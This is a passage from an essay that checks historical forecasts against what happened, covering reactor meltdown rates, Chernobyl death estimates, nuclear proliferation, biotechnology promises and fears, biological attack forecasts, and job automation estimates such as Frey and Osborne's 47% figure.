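Fukushima raises a different problem, because one tsunami caused three cores to melt. Rose and Sweeting count this as one accident. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, count three damaged cores there, one at Chernobyl and one at Three Mile Island. Five cores in 21,000 reactor-years is one per 4,200 reactor-years, almost five times the predicted rate. Counting cores makes sense for comparing rates, since the prediction was per reactor. But the probabilities in the table assume independent accidents, so the three Fukushima cores cannot be counted separately there.

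On most of these counts, the best estimate was too low by a factor of two to five. This is a serious error, but almost within the team's own margin. The paper *WASH-1400* (1981), which compared the study with early operating experience, had concluded that the study's median could be too low by at most a factor of four.

The risk also seems to have changed a lot over the period covered by the long-run average. Wheatley and colleagues estimate it from near misses, by adding up the chances that each incident would have ended in core damage and dividing by the years of reactor operation. Ten incidents with a 1 in 1,000 chance each, over 1,000 reactor-years, imply a risk of 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. They report that American regulators used this method to put the risk for 1969–1979 at about 1 in 430, and find that it has since fallen by a factor of around a hundred. If so, Rasmussen's team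 greatly underestimated the risk from the reactors it studied, but overestimated the risk from the same reactors after the repairs that followed Three Mile Island.

The early figure is probably too high because it treats the meltdown at Three Mile Island as certain once the valve stuck. The later figure may be too low because engineers still have trouble anticipating every kind of failure. Between 2000 and 2010, the regulators' models failed to capture 30% of the significant near misses.

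Extrapolating from past accidents can also mislead. Rose and Sweeting found four core melts in 14,766 reactor-years to 2011, or 1 in 3,700, and from this rate expected about three more in 25 years. In the more than 6,000 reactor-years since then, about 1.7 core melts would be expected at that rate, but none has been reported at a power reactor. If their estimate was right, the chance of seeing none was about 18%, so the record is only slight evidence against it.

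### How many people Chernobyl killed

Deaths from nuclear accidents are harder to count than meltdowns. The explosion at Chernobyl and the radiation sickness that followed killed about thirty workers and firefighters within months. There is no similar list of deaths from later cancers, because doctors usually cannot tell a cancer caused by radiation from any other.

Forecasters add up the doses people received and multiply the total by a risk per unit of dose, usually assuming that even the smallest dose carries a proportionate risk. If the risk of fatal cancer is 5% per sievert, a million people who each receive a hundredth of a sievert will suffer 500 extra deaths, although each person's risk rises by only 0.05 percentage points.

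Estimates of deaths from the Chernobyl accident vary enormously. In 2005 the Chernobyl Forum, a group of United Nations agencies and governments, projected up to 4,000 deaths among the 600,000 most exposed people. The epidemiologist Elisabeth Cardis and colleagues projected about 16,000 deaths across Europe by 2065. Greenpeace projected about 93,000 fatal cancers. In a 2009 book, the Russian biologist Alexey Yablokov and two co-authors claimed 985,000 deaths from all causes by 2004. Some of these figures are compatible because they cover different populations and periods.

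Health studies could hardly confirm even the lowest of these forecasts, 4,000 extra cancer deaths among the 600,000 most exposed people. About 100,000 of them would die of cancer without any accident, so the increase is 4%. Nobody knows the normal death rate for these people to within 4%, because smoking, drinking and medical record-keeping all changed after the Soviet Union collapsed. Random variation is a smaller problem, at only about 300 deaths in a count of 100,000. Across Europe, where several hundred million other cancers would occur over the same decades, the projected increase is closer to 0.01%.

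Rasmussen's team had calculated that a very severe accident might cause 170 extra cancers a year in a population that already had 17,000, and said that only thyroid illness would be noticeable. At Chernobyl the clearest effect was indeed on the thyroid. By 2005 doctors had found more than 6,000 thyroid cancers among people exposed as children or teenagers, and fifteen of these had been fatal. The disease is normally rare at that age, so the increase was easy to see.

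Some large claims can be tested. If fallout had caused 100,000 extra cancer deaths among the 600,000 most exposed people, it would have doubled their cancer deaths, and researchers would have noticed. The same number spread across Europe would be undetectable. Yablokov and his co-authors relied heavily on comparing more and less contaminated regions, and blamed fallout for the difference in death rates. To check this, a grader needs to know how many people would have died without the accident, which the two sides dispute. Death rates rose sharply in the 1990s in parts of Russia that received little fallout, so anyone using this method could easily blame radiation for deaths from poverty and alcohol.

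The failure to detect these deaths does not support the low projections either, because a count that cannot detect 16,000 deaths in Europe would look the same whether there were 16,000 or none.

### The spread of nuclear weapons

Forecasts of nuclear proliferation are easier to check because they often name countries. Yusuf (2009), in *Predicting Proliferation*, reviewed sixty years of such forecasts by American intelligence agencies and independent experts. He found that most predicted weapons would spread faster than they did, and that the independent experts were more pessimistic than the agencies.

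In February 1963 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told President John F. Kennedy that at least eight more countries might have nuclear weapons within a decade. China tested a bomb in 1964, and Israel is widely believed to have built one by the end of the 1960s. India tested a device in 1974, shortly after the forecast period ended, and South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them. Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany never built any. Counting Israel, four of the eight countries built nuclear weapons, two of them within the decade.

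A month after McNamara's memo, Kennedy publicly raised the possibility of 15 to 25 nuclear states in the 1970s. There are nine today. The British writer Leonard Beaton suggested in 1966 that there could be 32 by 1995. Four years earlier, he and John Maddox had argued that the right incentives could persuade capable countries to do without the bomb. He changed his mind after China's test, but his earlier view was much closer to the truth.

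Forecasters also made some large errors in the other direction, expecting first tests later than they happened. An American intelligence report issued five days before the first Soviet test in August 1949 still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. In 1962 analysts thought a Chinese test might be delayed for several years beyond 1963. But they usually overestimated the size of the Soviet arsenal. A 1957 estimate allowed for up to 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, when the Soviet Union had four.

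Yusuf does not score the forecasts numerically, and many would be hard to score because they said only what countries "could" do. For example, Kennedy's figure of 25 nuclear states would have been reasonable if he meant it as a 5% possibility, but badly wrong if he expected that many.

Pelopidas (2011), in *The Oracles of Proliferation*, blames the pessimism partly on the word "proliferation", which experts borrowed from biology. Cells multiply by themselves, and one division leads to more. Applied to weapons, the word suggests that any country able to build a bomb will do so, and that its neighbours will follow. It also leads experts to forget the countries that gave up. The most pessimistic count he found included 39 countries whose nuclear activities might have led to a bomb. Only ten obtained one, while 28 abandoned the attempt. Egypt dropped its programme around 1970, even though its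 military position had worsened and Israel's programme had become better known.

The figures are more convincing than the explanation. According to Pelopidas, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter first applied the word "proliferation" to nuclear weapons in 1961. But a year earlier, the British politician Denis Healey had written that no country had resisted the temptation to build the bomb once it could. Healey had only a handful of cases to go on, and this small sample may have misled him. The metaphor could still have helped the belief survive after Sweden and others had disproved it.

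The forecasts may also have been self-defeating. Fear of a world full of nuclear states encouraged governments to negotiate the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, and the United States promised to defend allies such as West Germany and Japan. McNamara's memo was explicitly about the spread of weapons with and without a test ban treaty, and three of the existing nuclear powers signed a partial ban six months later. It would be unfair to grade his list as a prediction of what would happen whatever governments did.

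Prevention explains less of the error in later forecasts. In 1975, with the treaty already in force, the Central Intelligence Agency named ten more countries with the potential and the incentives to develop nuclear explosives. Only Pakistan and South Africa did so. American pressure helped to stop Taiwan and South Korea, so some of the other eight might have built bombs without it. But American protection did not stop Britain or France from building bombs, and Libya gave up its programme without such protection. The forecasters seem to have underestimated both what governments could prevent and how many countries would decide against the bomb for their own reasons.

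### Snow's certainty

In December 1960 the British novelist and physicist C. P. Snow warned American scientists that, without an agreement to restrain the arms race, nuclear bombs would go off within ten years. He called this a certainty. He also predicted, correctly, that China would soon have the bomb, but the decade passed without a nuclear attack or an accidental nuclear explosion.

Snow could point to the partial test ban of 1963 as the sort of agreement he had wanted. But the ban only partly excuses his failed prediction, because the superpowers went on building weapons much as he had feared. Survivorship bias does not excuse it, because he predicted that some bombs would go off, not that everyone would die. If his confidence is taken as 99%, his Brier score for the prediction is 0.98, close to the worst possible score of 1. An estimate of 10% would have scored 0.01.

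## Biotechnology promises and fears, followed up

Nobody keeps official figures on how many promising results in biology turn into treatments, so someone has to trace each one individually. Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis (2003), in *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications*, traced 101 articles published between 1979 and 1983 in six leading journals, including Science, Nature and Cell. Each article clearly stated that its findings could lead to a new treatment or means of prevention.

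By October 2002, researchers had tested 27 of the 101 technologies in at least one published randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the treatment. Nineteen had at least one favourable trial. Regulators had licensed five, and doctors used only one of those extensively. The hit rate is therefore 19% if the promise was a treatment that would work in patients, 5% if it was one that patients could get, and 1% if it was one that many of them would get. The summary of results gives no probabilities for the biologists' predictions, so their calibration is unknown.

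Two decades may also be too short a follow-up. When a discovery leads to an influential study in humans, the median delay is 24 years, according to figures quoted in *Identifying translational science within the triangle of biomedicine*. But technologies with no published human study after 10 to 12 years seldom had one later, so the number of successes has probably not risen much since.

Trials came about eight times faster when an article had an author who worked in industry. Companies may push their own ideas harder, or they may have joined the projects with the best prospects. In *Materializing research promises*, Ioannidis thinks many of the promises were premature. Biologists in the 1980s typically studied one or a few chemical pathways, while most common diseases involve dozens or hundreds of genes.

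Cancer research seems to do better. Waters and Prasad (2021), in *How often do highly promising cancer biology discoveries translate into effective treatments?*, followed 88 articles from 1999 to 2009 that used words such as "breakthrough", and found that doctors had adopted 17 of the treatments (19%). Regulators approved five of the 17 within a year of the article, and some of these treatments, such as the cervical cancer vaccine, were already nearly ready when the article appeared. Without those five, the rate is 14%. Only eight of the 88 articles led to a treatment shown to lengthen patients' lives.

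*Analysis of animal-to-human translation* (Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues, 2024) also reports the lower figure of about one in twenty. Of 281 therapies first tested in animals at least ten years earlier, 40% reached a randomised trial but only 5% were approved. Positive results in animals and in people agreed 86% of the time, so misleading animal results can't fully explain the low approval rate. Ineichen and colleagues suspect that many early human trials also have weak designs.

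### Francis Collins's forecasts for 2010

In June 2000 President Bill Clinton announced the first survey of the human genome and said it would revolutionise the treatment of most diseases, but he gave no date. The geneticist Francis Collins, who led the public genome project, made six forecasts for 2010. Ten years later he graded them himself in *Has the revolution arrived?* (Collins, 2010) and judged that all six had come true "with some caveats".

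| Forecast for 2010 | What had happened |
|---|---|
| Predictive genetic tests for a dozen conditions | Doctors routinely tested for inherited risks of breast and colon cancer, and companies sold many other tests to the public |
| Ways to reduce the risk for several of these | People at high risk could have frequent colonoscopies or preventive surgery |
| Many primary-care providers begin to practise genetic medicine | Collins wrote that the genome project had not yet directly affected most people's care |
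| Genetic testing of embryos widely available, its limits fiercely debated | Clinics had begun offering such tests around 1990 |
| A ban on genetic discrimination in the United States | A 2008 law bound employers and health insurers, but not life insurers |
| Access to genetic medicine still inequitable | It was |

The third forecast is the most doubtful, although the words "many" and "begin" make it hard to call false. The sixth was close to certain, since access to most medicine is unequal. Collins said he was reproducing his list verbatim, but his June 2010 slides, *Perspectives on the Human Genome Project*, word the fifth forecast differently. There he predicted "reasonably effective" federal solutions to genetic discrimination and privacy, which is a harder test than whether a ban exists.

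The list also leaves out Collins's forecast, made around 2000, that gene therapy would succeed for a few conditions by 2010. Gene therapy treats a disease by adding or changing genes in a patient's cells. In August 2009 the Food and Drug Administration had still not approved any gene therapy, according to its *Approved Products* page. The biotechnology magazine GEN, which asked experts to review his predictions in 2021, counts this one as coming true a little late.

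Joyner and Paneth (2019) judged Collins much more harshly, but on different claims. They examined a 1999 article in which he imagined medicine in 2010, and his remark in 2000 that "a complete transformation in therapeutic medicine" might come in another 15 or 20 years. They concluded that this transformation had not happened. In the article, a young smoker learns that his genes raise his risk of lung cancer sixfold, which persuades him to quit. Joyner and Paneth reply that nobody has since found a gene with so large an effect, and that a review of 18 studies did not support the idea that telling people their genetic risk changes their behaviour. They add that the smoker already had reason enough to quit, because smoking itself multiplies the risk by at least twenty.

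The two verdicts are compatible because Collins's six forecasts are mostly about what would be available and what the law would be, whereas Joyner and Paneth asked whether patients were healthier. Wise found the same gap between predictions of a technology and predictions of its effects. Judging Collins as a forecaster requires looking at both the six forecasts and the predicted transformation, which was the claim that interested the public and justified the money.

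Joyner and Paneth's test could not detect a cure for a rare disease. They complain that the genome project has had no visible effect on life expectancy, but if a treatment gave seventy more years of life to one child in every 10,000, average life expectancy would rise by less than three days.

### Too early in the short run, too timid in the long run?

Collins defended the slow progress by citing what he called the First Law of Technology, that people overestimate the effects of a new technology in the short term and underestimate them in the long term. The rule is usually named after the American futurist Roy Amara.

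The first half is easy to test, and Collins's critics would agree with it. Confirming the second half requires a long-range forecast that proved too modest, but Collins's forecasts for 2020, made about twenty years ahead, were on the whole too optimistic. *Implications of the Genome Project for Medical Science*, by Collins, McKusick and Jegalian, predicted that by then every tumour would probably undergo molecular fingerprinting to guide treatment. It also predicted that gene-based "designer drugs" would be arriving for diabetes, hypertension and mental illness, and that doctors would routinely check how a patient's genes affect the response to many drugs.

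The oncologist Jesse Salk told GEN that doctors routinely use many genetic markers to choose cancer drugs, and that Collins was more right than he probably realised. But the pharmacist Mary Relling said that testing patients' genes before prescribing was still relatively rare. GEN called the forecasts "fairly accurate" overall, though several of its experts ran companies in the fields they were judging.

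The rule can also keep a forecast from ever being proved wrong if "the short term" means the time so far. In 2000, Collins said the transformation was 15 or 20 years away. In 2010, HealthDay quoted him as saying that most of the revolution lay in the next 10 to 20 years. Collins's *A genome story* put the benefits one or two decades away, "or however long it takes", a prediction that no outcome could contradict.

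Collins's worst underestimate was of how quickly sequencing would get cheaper. He expected the cost of reading a person's whole genome to fall below $1,000 by 2030, but the company Illumina claimed to have reached that price in 2014. This is the opposite of what the rule predicts for the short term. By 2010, after ten years of falling prices, Collins expected the $1,000 genome within three to five years, and he was right. As with Albright's computing forecasts, a visible price trend helped, but cheap sequencing did not bring cheap cures as quickly.

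### Gene therapy in 2026

Gene therapy seems to be the best case for the rule. It raised hopes of quick solutions to a long list of diseases in the early 1990s, and then, as the National Human Genome Research Institute recounts, suffered a series of disappointments that included the death of a young man in an American trial in 1999. Citeline's *Gene, Cell, & RNA Therapy Landscape Report* (2026) lists 45 gene therapies approved somewhere in the world, counting treatments made from genetically modified cells. Sorted by year of first approval, they show how late the growth came:

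| First approved | Gene therapies |
|---|---|
| 2004–2010 | 3 |
| 2011–2020 | 10 |
| 2021–June 2026 | 32 |

The first three were cancer treatments in China and the Philippines. Newer methods are also succeeding in late trials. In June 2026, *Intellia touts ‘paradigm-shifting’ phase 3 data for one-time HAE treatment* (Maddox, 2026) reported that a treatment that edits genes inside the body had met its goals against hereditary angioedema, a rare swelling disorder. In November, a therapy that rewrites single letters of DNA met its goal in sickle cell disease, according to *Beam’s base editing therapy for sickle cell hits goal in pivotal trial* (Gardner, 2026).

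People who dismissed the field after 1999 were therefore wrong. Earlier enthusiasts do not seem to have underestimated the long run, though, because they had expected far more than this by now. Of Citeline's 45 therapies, 24 treat cancers and 17 treat inherited disorders. None treats diabetes, high blood pressure or mental illness. Collins forecast gene therapies and gene-based drugs for many diseases by 2030 and for most by 2040. The first forecast may prove correct, since gene-based drugs are a broad class and "many" is vague, but the second would require very rapid progress.

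Joyner and Paneth wrote in 2019 that researchers had largely abandoned the idea of gene therapy for common diseases, and this now looks premature. High cholesterol is very common, and The Biotech Times' *CRISPR Therapeutics' CTX310 shows durable lipid cuts at one year* (2026) describes an early trial in which LDL cholesterol was 53% lower a year after a single infusion. Such a trial can't show whether patients will have fewer heart attacks.

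American regulators are trying to make gene therapies easier to approve. Their October 2026 framework, described in Jensen (2026), *FDA unveils guidance for ‘plug and play’ gene therapies*, covers therapies that help different subsets of patients with the same disease. But the long-term harms of gene therapy are still uncertain. A week after the framework, McKenzie (2026), *Novartis confirms 9 reported cases of tumors in patients treated with Zolgensma*, covered nine reports of tumours after a gene therapy for spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. These reports do not establish that the therapy caused the tumours. That would require knowing how many tumours to expect in similar children who had not received it.

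### Gene splicing and Asilomar

Mazur's list of health warnings ends in 1971, just before the main scares about biotechnology began. In 1973 American biologists spliced foreign genes into *Escherichia coli*, a species of bacterium that lives in the human gut. The bacteria copied the new genes every time they divided. Some of the biologists' colleagues wanted to use this technique, known as recombinant DNA, to add genes from viruses that cause tumours in animals. Others feared that such a strain might escape and spread cancer, or that bacteria with added genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance would cause untreatable infections.

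In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists to postpone the riskiest experiments. About 140 people met the following February at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with safeguards. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the lab.

Most of the scientists at Asilomar described a danger they could not rule out, but did not predict disaster. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff came closer to doing so when he wrote to the journal Science in 1976 that genetic meddling was "bound to give evil results", though he did not say which results or when.

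The expected epidemics never came. Berg (2008), in *Meetings that changed the world*, wrote that scientists had carried out millions of experiments with the technique without a documented hazard to public health. Safeguards cannot explain most of this safety record, because the American government began relaxing its rules within a few years and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. Government researchers had also measured the danger directly, as the late tests of embedded chips did before the year 2000. They put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria, gave the bacteria to mice, and found that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself.

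Chargaff's warning was a false alarm as far as accidents with ordinary gene splicing are concerned. There is less evidence about deliberate harm, which the Asilomar organisers left off the agenda. Former Soviet weapons scientists later described using genetic engineering to make dangerous bacteria resistant to antibiotics.

### Test-tube babies

In the early 1970s the British physiologist Robert Edwards was trying to fertilise human eggs in the laboratory and return the embryos to the womb. The ethicist Leon Kass objected in 1971 that nobody could know beforehand whether the procedure would produce damaged children, so trying it would be an unethical experiment on them. The same year, the biologist James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, told Edwards he would have to accept infanticide because there would be many mistakes.

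Louise Brown, the first child conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born healthy in July 1978, and more than ten million others have followed. Watson's warning was badly wrong, but there is some risk of birth defects. Davies, Moore and colleagues (2012), in *Reproductive Technologies and the Risk of Birth Defects*, compared more than 300,000 births in South Australia and found defects in 8.3% of children conceived with medical help and 5.8% of the rest. Much of the difference seems to come from the parents, because after adjusting for their age, health and other factors, the study found no clear excess with standard IVF. An excess remained when doctors had injected a single sperm into the egg, a technique clinics adopted only in the 1990s.

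A larger harm, mostly unrelated to embryo damage, came from transferring several embryos at once, which doctors often did to improve the chance of pregnancy. Around 2000, about half of the babies from American clinics were twins or triplets, who are more often premature. Clinics later reduced this harm by transferring fewer embryos.

In *Moving Toward the Clonal Man*, a 1971 article for The Atlantic, Watson also predicted that a cloned human being would most likely appear within twenty to fifty years if research continued without direction. The fifty years ended in 2021 without a confirmed human clone. Many countries banned human cloning after the birth of Dolly the sheep, so his condition was not fully met, which partly excuses the forecast.

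### Genetically modified crops

Farmers began growing genetically modified crops on a large scale in 1996, mainly maize, cotton and soybeans that could survive a weedkiller or produce their own insecticide. Opponents predicted new allergies and diseases, weeds that no chemical could kill, and damage to wildlife. Supporters promised larger harvests. Hansen and Tickner classed these crops as undecided, but later evidence is more definite on several points.

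*Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), a report by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, found no evidence that foods from these crops were riskier to eat than other foods. Part of the evidence was a comparison of North America, where people had eaten these foods since the 1990s, with western Europe, where people had eaten few of them. Rates of cancer, obesity, diabetes and several other conditions did not diverge as warnings about these foods had implied. National trends would hide a small effect, but the evidence against a large one is strong.

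One allergy warning was sound. In the 1990s a seed company added a Brazil nut gene to soybeans to make better animal feed, but it dropped the project after tests showed that people allergic to the nuts would react to the beans.

The warning about weeds came true, often because farmers sprayed the weedkiller glyphosate so heavily that weeds evolved resistance on their own. The committee called this resistance a major agricultural problem. Many critics had expected resistance genes to spread from crops to wild relatives instead. The fear for monarch butterflies concerned pollen from insecticide-producing maize, which had killed caterpillars in a laboratory. Field studies found little danger from the pollen, but weedkiller used on resistant crops also destroys milkweed, the caterpillars' only food. Biologists still disagree about how much this has contributed to the butterfly's decline.

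The predictions of a boom were no more accurate than the health warnings. The committee found that some modified crops reduced losses to insects, but national data did not show American yields rising faster than before.

### Forecasts of biological attack

Forecasts of biological attacks, the subject of a bet between the astronomer Martin Rees and the psychologist Steven Pinker, are easier to score because they come with dates. In 2005 the American senator Richard Lugar published *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*, which surveyed 85 security experts. On average, they estimated the chance of a biological attack somewhere in the world at about 20% within five years and 33% within ten.

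Whether the 33% estimate was reasonable depends on the size of attack they had in mind. There had been two well-known attacks in the previous thirty years. A religious group in Oregon gave 751 people food poisoning in 1984, and letters containing anthrax killed five Americans in 2001. That rate implies roughly an even chance of another attack within ten years, so 33% was modest for attacks on that scale. It was a bold estimate for an attack that killed hundreds or thousands, which had no recent precedent.

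No major biological attack had happened by 2015. If the experts' 33% referred to such an attack, their Brier score is 0.11, against 0.0004 for a sceptic who had said 2% (lower is better). The outcome is only weak evidence for the sceptic, though, because a decade without a major attack had a 67% chance on the experts' figure and a 98% chance on the sceptic's, a ratio of about 1.5 to 1.

The survey also put the ten-year risk of any attack with nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological weapons as high as 70%. This broader forecast came true in August 2013, when rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus.

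*World at Risk*, a December 2008 report by a commission the US Congress created, predicted that terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013 unless the world acted decisively and urgently. It considered a biological weapon more likely than a nuclear one. The 2013 sarin attack in Syria fell within the deadline, but the United States and its allies blamed the Syrian government, not terrorists. In April 2013 someone mailed letters containing ricin, a plant poison, to President Barack Obama and a senator, but nobody was hurt, so the letters hardly count as an instance of mass destruction.

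If "more likely than not" meant 60%, the commission's Brier score is 0.36, worse than the 0.25 it would have received for a forecast of 50%. It is hard to argue that the warning prevented an attack by prompting the decisive action the commission called for, because in January 2010 the commission itself gave the American government an F for its ability to respond quickly to a biological attack.

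## Job automation forecasts compared with employment data

Governments count jobs every month, so a forecast of mass unemployment is easier to check than a forecast of a biological attack. It is harder to tell why employment changed, because automation, recessions, epidemics and population growth all affect it.

### Forecasts from 1930 to 1966

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the British economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that within a century people would share out the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week. He also expected living standards in advanced countries to rise four- to eightfold, provided there were no major wars or large population growth.

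Keynes's forecast of a 15-hour working week by 2030 will almost certainly fail. AIER, an American free-market research institute, puts the average British working week at 45 hours around 1930 and 32 hours more recently. That is a drop of 13 hours, compared with the 30 Keynes expected, and some of it comes from the growth of part-time work. Keynes had assumed there would be no major wars, but the Second World War hardly excuses the error, because British output per person has still more than quadrupled. People became about as rich as he expected, but they used most of the gain to buy more rather than work less.

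Keynes also assumed that working hours would fall faster than they had before. The full-time American week fell from 69 hours in 1830 to 47 in 1930, and another drop of the same size would have left it at 25.

Keynes's forecast of working hours looks more accurate when hours are counted over a whole lifetime. Crafts (2022), in *The 15-Hour Week*, calculates that the time a British person could expect to spend on leisure and home production rose by 58% between 1931 and 2011, rather more than Keynes would have expected. Most of the increase comes from longer lives and longer retirements. But home production includes cooking and cleaning, which Keynes did not expect people to do with their free time.

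In 1949 the American mathematician Norbert Wiener, founder of cybernetics, the study of automatic control, wrote to Walter Reuther, the head of the car workers' union. He warned that automatic factories would probably bring on a crisis within ten to twenty years. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) he predicted unemployment that would make the Depression of the 1930s "seem a pleasant joke". American unemployment had reached about 25% in 1933. From 1959 to 1969, the period he gave, the annual average never exceeded 7%, and manufacturing employment did not peak until 1979.

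In March 1964 a group that included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. They argued that computers and automatic machines were creating "almost unlimited productive capacity" that needed less and less human labour, and proposed a guaranteed income. They gave no date for mass unemployment, but wrote as if the change had already begun.

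Congress set up a commission on automation the same year, with Reuther as a member. Its 1966 report, *Technology and the American Economy*, disagreed with the memorandum. The commission accepted that machines destroy particular jobs, but argued that total employment depends on demand. If output per hour grows by 3% a year and the labour force by 1.5%, for example, the economy must grow by about 4.5% a year to keep unemployment from rising. The commission blamed slow growth, not a sudden leap in technology, for the high unemployment of the preceding years.

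Events soon supported the commission's view. Michael Handel of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the US government's employment statistics agency, says that growth picked up in the late 1960s, unemployment fell to 3.5%, and the issue faded. This was an easy test of the commission's view, because spending on the Vietnam War was adding to demand. The unemployment rate also leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. In the mid-1960s about 3% of American men aged 25 to 54 were neither working nor looking for work, compared with about 11% in recent years. Economists disagree about how much of that increase is due to machines.

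### How Frey and Osborne arrived at 47%

*The Future of Employment* (2013), by the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the Oxford machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne, estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. Frey and Osborne began by reading the official task descriptions of 70 occupations with a group of other machine-learning researchers and judging whether state-of-the-art equipment could do all the tasks in each, given enough data. They chose only occupations they felt confident about. They labelled 37 as automatable, including accountants, taxi drivers and dishwashers, and 33 as not automatable, including surgeons, clergy and plumbers.

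They then trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones. It used nine scores for each occupation from a US government database, such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. These stood for three things that Frey and Osborne thought machines did badly: handling objects in untidy surroundings, being creative, and dealing with people. For each of 702 occupations the classifier calculated a number *f*, which was higher the more the occupation resembled those marked automatable, and converted it into a probability:

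P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

An *f* of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and an *f* of 0.85 gives about 70%.

Finally, they counted every worker in an occupation with a probability of 70% or more as being at high risk. This included all tyre repairers, at 70%, but no maids and housekeeping cleaners, at 69%. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, show that the share of jobs at high risk would have been 64% with a threshold of 50%, and 31% with a threshold of 90%.

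Frey and Osborne tested the classifier 100 times, each time training it on half of the 70 labelled occupations and having it predict the labels of the other half. Given one occupation labelled automatable and one labelled not automatable, it ranked the automatable one higher about 89% of the time. This shows that the researchers labelled occupations consistently, but their labels could still be wrong.

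Some of the labels look doubtful. Coelli and Borland point out that the official tasks of accountants and auditors include interviewing workers and advising managers. In 2013 no company ran a driverless taxi service, so the label for taxi drivers was partly a forecast. Coelli and Borland also found that the classifier gave higher probabilities to jobs that require more dexterity or more work in cramped spaces, although Frey and Osborne regarded both as obstacles to automation.

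### Whether the 47% was a prediction

In *Automation and the future of work*, Osborne and Frey (2018) replied to people who had read the figure as a forecast of mass unemployment. "Our study wasn't even a prediction," they wrote. They had estimated how many jobs machines could do, without predicting how many would be automated. They compared their work to a 1960 essay by Herbert Simon, who is better known for bolder forecasts about machines. The essay foresaw the decline of routine jobs but gave no date for it.

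The original paper supports much of this defence. Frey and Osborne wrote in 2013 that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated", and listed wages, regulation and public resistance among the factors they left out. But they also wrote that the jobs at high risk were potentially automatable over "perhaps a decade or two", that machines were likely to replace the riskiest ones "relatively soon", and that truck driving "will soon be automated". Readers could reasonably take these statements as predictions. Frey told the New Statesman in 2020 that the study was "the most methodologically solid prediction out there", but insisted that a job at risk will not necessarily disappear.

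Other researchers reached much lower figures from the same 70 labels. A group at Mannheim estimated that 9% of American jobs were at risk, and the OECD estimated 14% across its mostly rich member countries. Both used surveys of individual workers and argued that people with the same job title do different tasks. Osborne and Frey replied that taxi drivers and cashiers do much the same work everywhere, and that the Mannheim model rated a job as safer if the worker had a doctorate. Coelli and Borland, who are critical of the 47% estimate, partly agree with Osborne and Frey. They attribute most of the gap between the 47% and Mannheim's 9% to Mannheim's use of only 39 broad occupational groups, which hides differences between jobs within each group.

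Osborne and Frey's experts had marked waiters as not automatable, but their classifier labeled the job automatable. Osborne and Frey considered the classifier "proven right" when Eatsa, a restaurant chain without waiters, opened. But Eatsa closed its last restaurants in 2019.

Their predictions about which jobs would resist automation also look doubtful now. They thought machines were unlikely to take over highly creative occupations "in the next decades", and gave writers and authors a 4% chance of automation. In *Rethinking Automation Risk*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) argue that generative AI has since overcome much of the obstacle that creativity posed. Writing is now among the tasks people most often and most successfully give to chatbots.

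### Three tests against employment data

Coelli and Borland compared Frey and Osborne's automation probabilities with employment growth in 701 occupations between 2013 and 2018, giving more weight to larger occupations. Employment grew by about 7.4% in high-risk occupations and 10.9% in the rest. This gap is in the expected direction but could easily be due to chance. The full probabilities predicted growth better than the division into high-risk and other occupations. Employment in an occupation with a probability of 100% grew 6.6 percentage points less than in one with a probability of 0%, a difference that would rarely arise by chance.

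Most of the success of Frey and Osborne's probabilities came from information that economists already had. Economists had for years sorted jobs by whether the work is routine and whether it is mental or manual. Employment in routine mental jobs, such as those of clerks and cashiers, grew by only about 1%, while employment in each of the other groups grew by 11% or 12%. Frey and Osborne had rated 81% of routine mental jobs as high-risk, so their probabilities were bound to have some success. Once Coelli and Borland took the older categories into account, they could not detect any additional predictive value in the probabilities.

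Handel, at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, collected 27 occupations that well-known writers on automation had used as examples of threatened jobs, such as truck drivers, translators and fast-food workers. Total employment in these occupations grew by 7.5% between 2008 and 2018, slightly faster than the 6.6% for all jobs. Employment grew by 13.9% in the ten occupations that older computer technology had hardly affected, and by only 2.7% in the other seventeen. The number of telemarketers fell by half, but Handel's colleagues attributed this mainly to caller identification and official do-not-call lists.

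Handel also calculated that a literal 47% loss of jobs over twenty years would require employment to shrink by about a quarter each decade. Between 1999 and 2018, only 15% of occupations, with 9% of jobs, declined that fast. This is a good argument against popular versions of the forecast, though Frey and Osborne never predicted that total employment would fall by 47%.

Broady and colleagues compared employment in 70 occupations from 2019 to 2024. Average employment fell by 3% in the occupations that Frey and Osborne had rated high-risk and by 6% in those rated moderate-risk, while it rose by 8% in low-risk occupations.

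| Test | Period | Occupations | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coelli and Borland | 2013–2018 | 701, weighted by size | High risk +7.4%, others +10.9% |
| Handel | 2008–2018 | 27 that writers called threatened | +7.5%, against +6.6% for all jobs |
| Broady and colleagues | 2019–2024 | 70, each counted equally | High risk −3%, moderate −6%, low +8% |

### Why the tests disagree

Handel's total depends heavily on two very large occupations. Fast-food and counter workers, and labourers who move freight and stock by hand, account for about 86% of the growth among the ten occupations that older computers had not affected. Handel suspects that online shopping created much of the demand for the labourers. This growth can hide losses elsewhere, but it is also evidence against the expectation that robots would have replaced warehouse workers by now.

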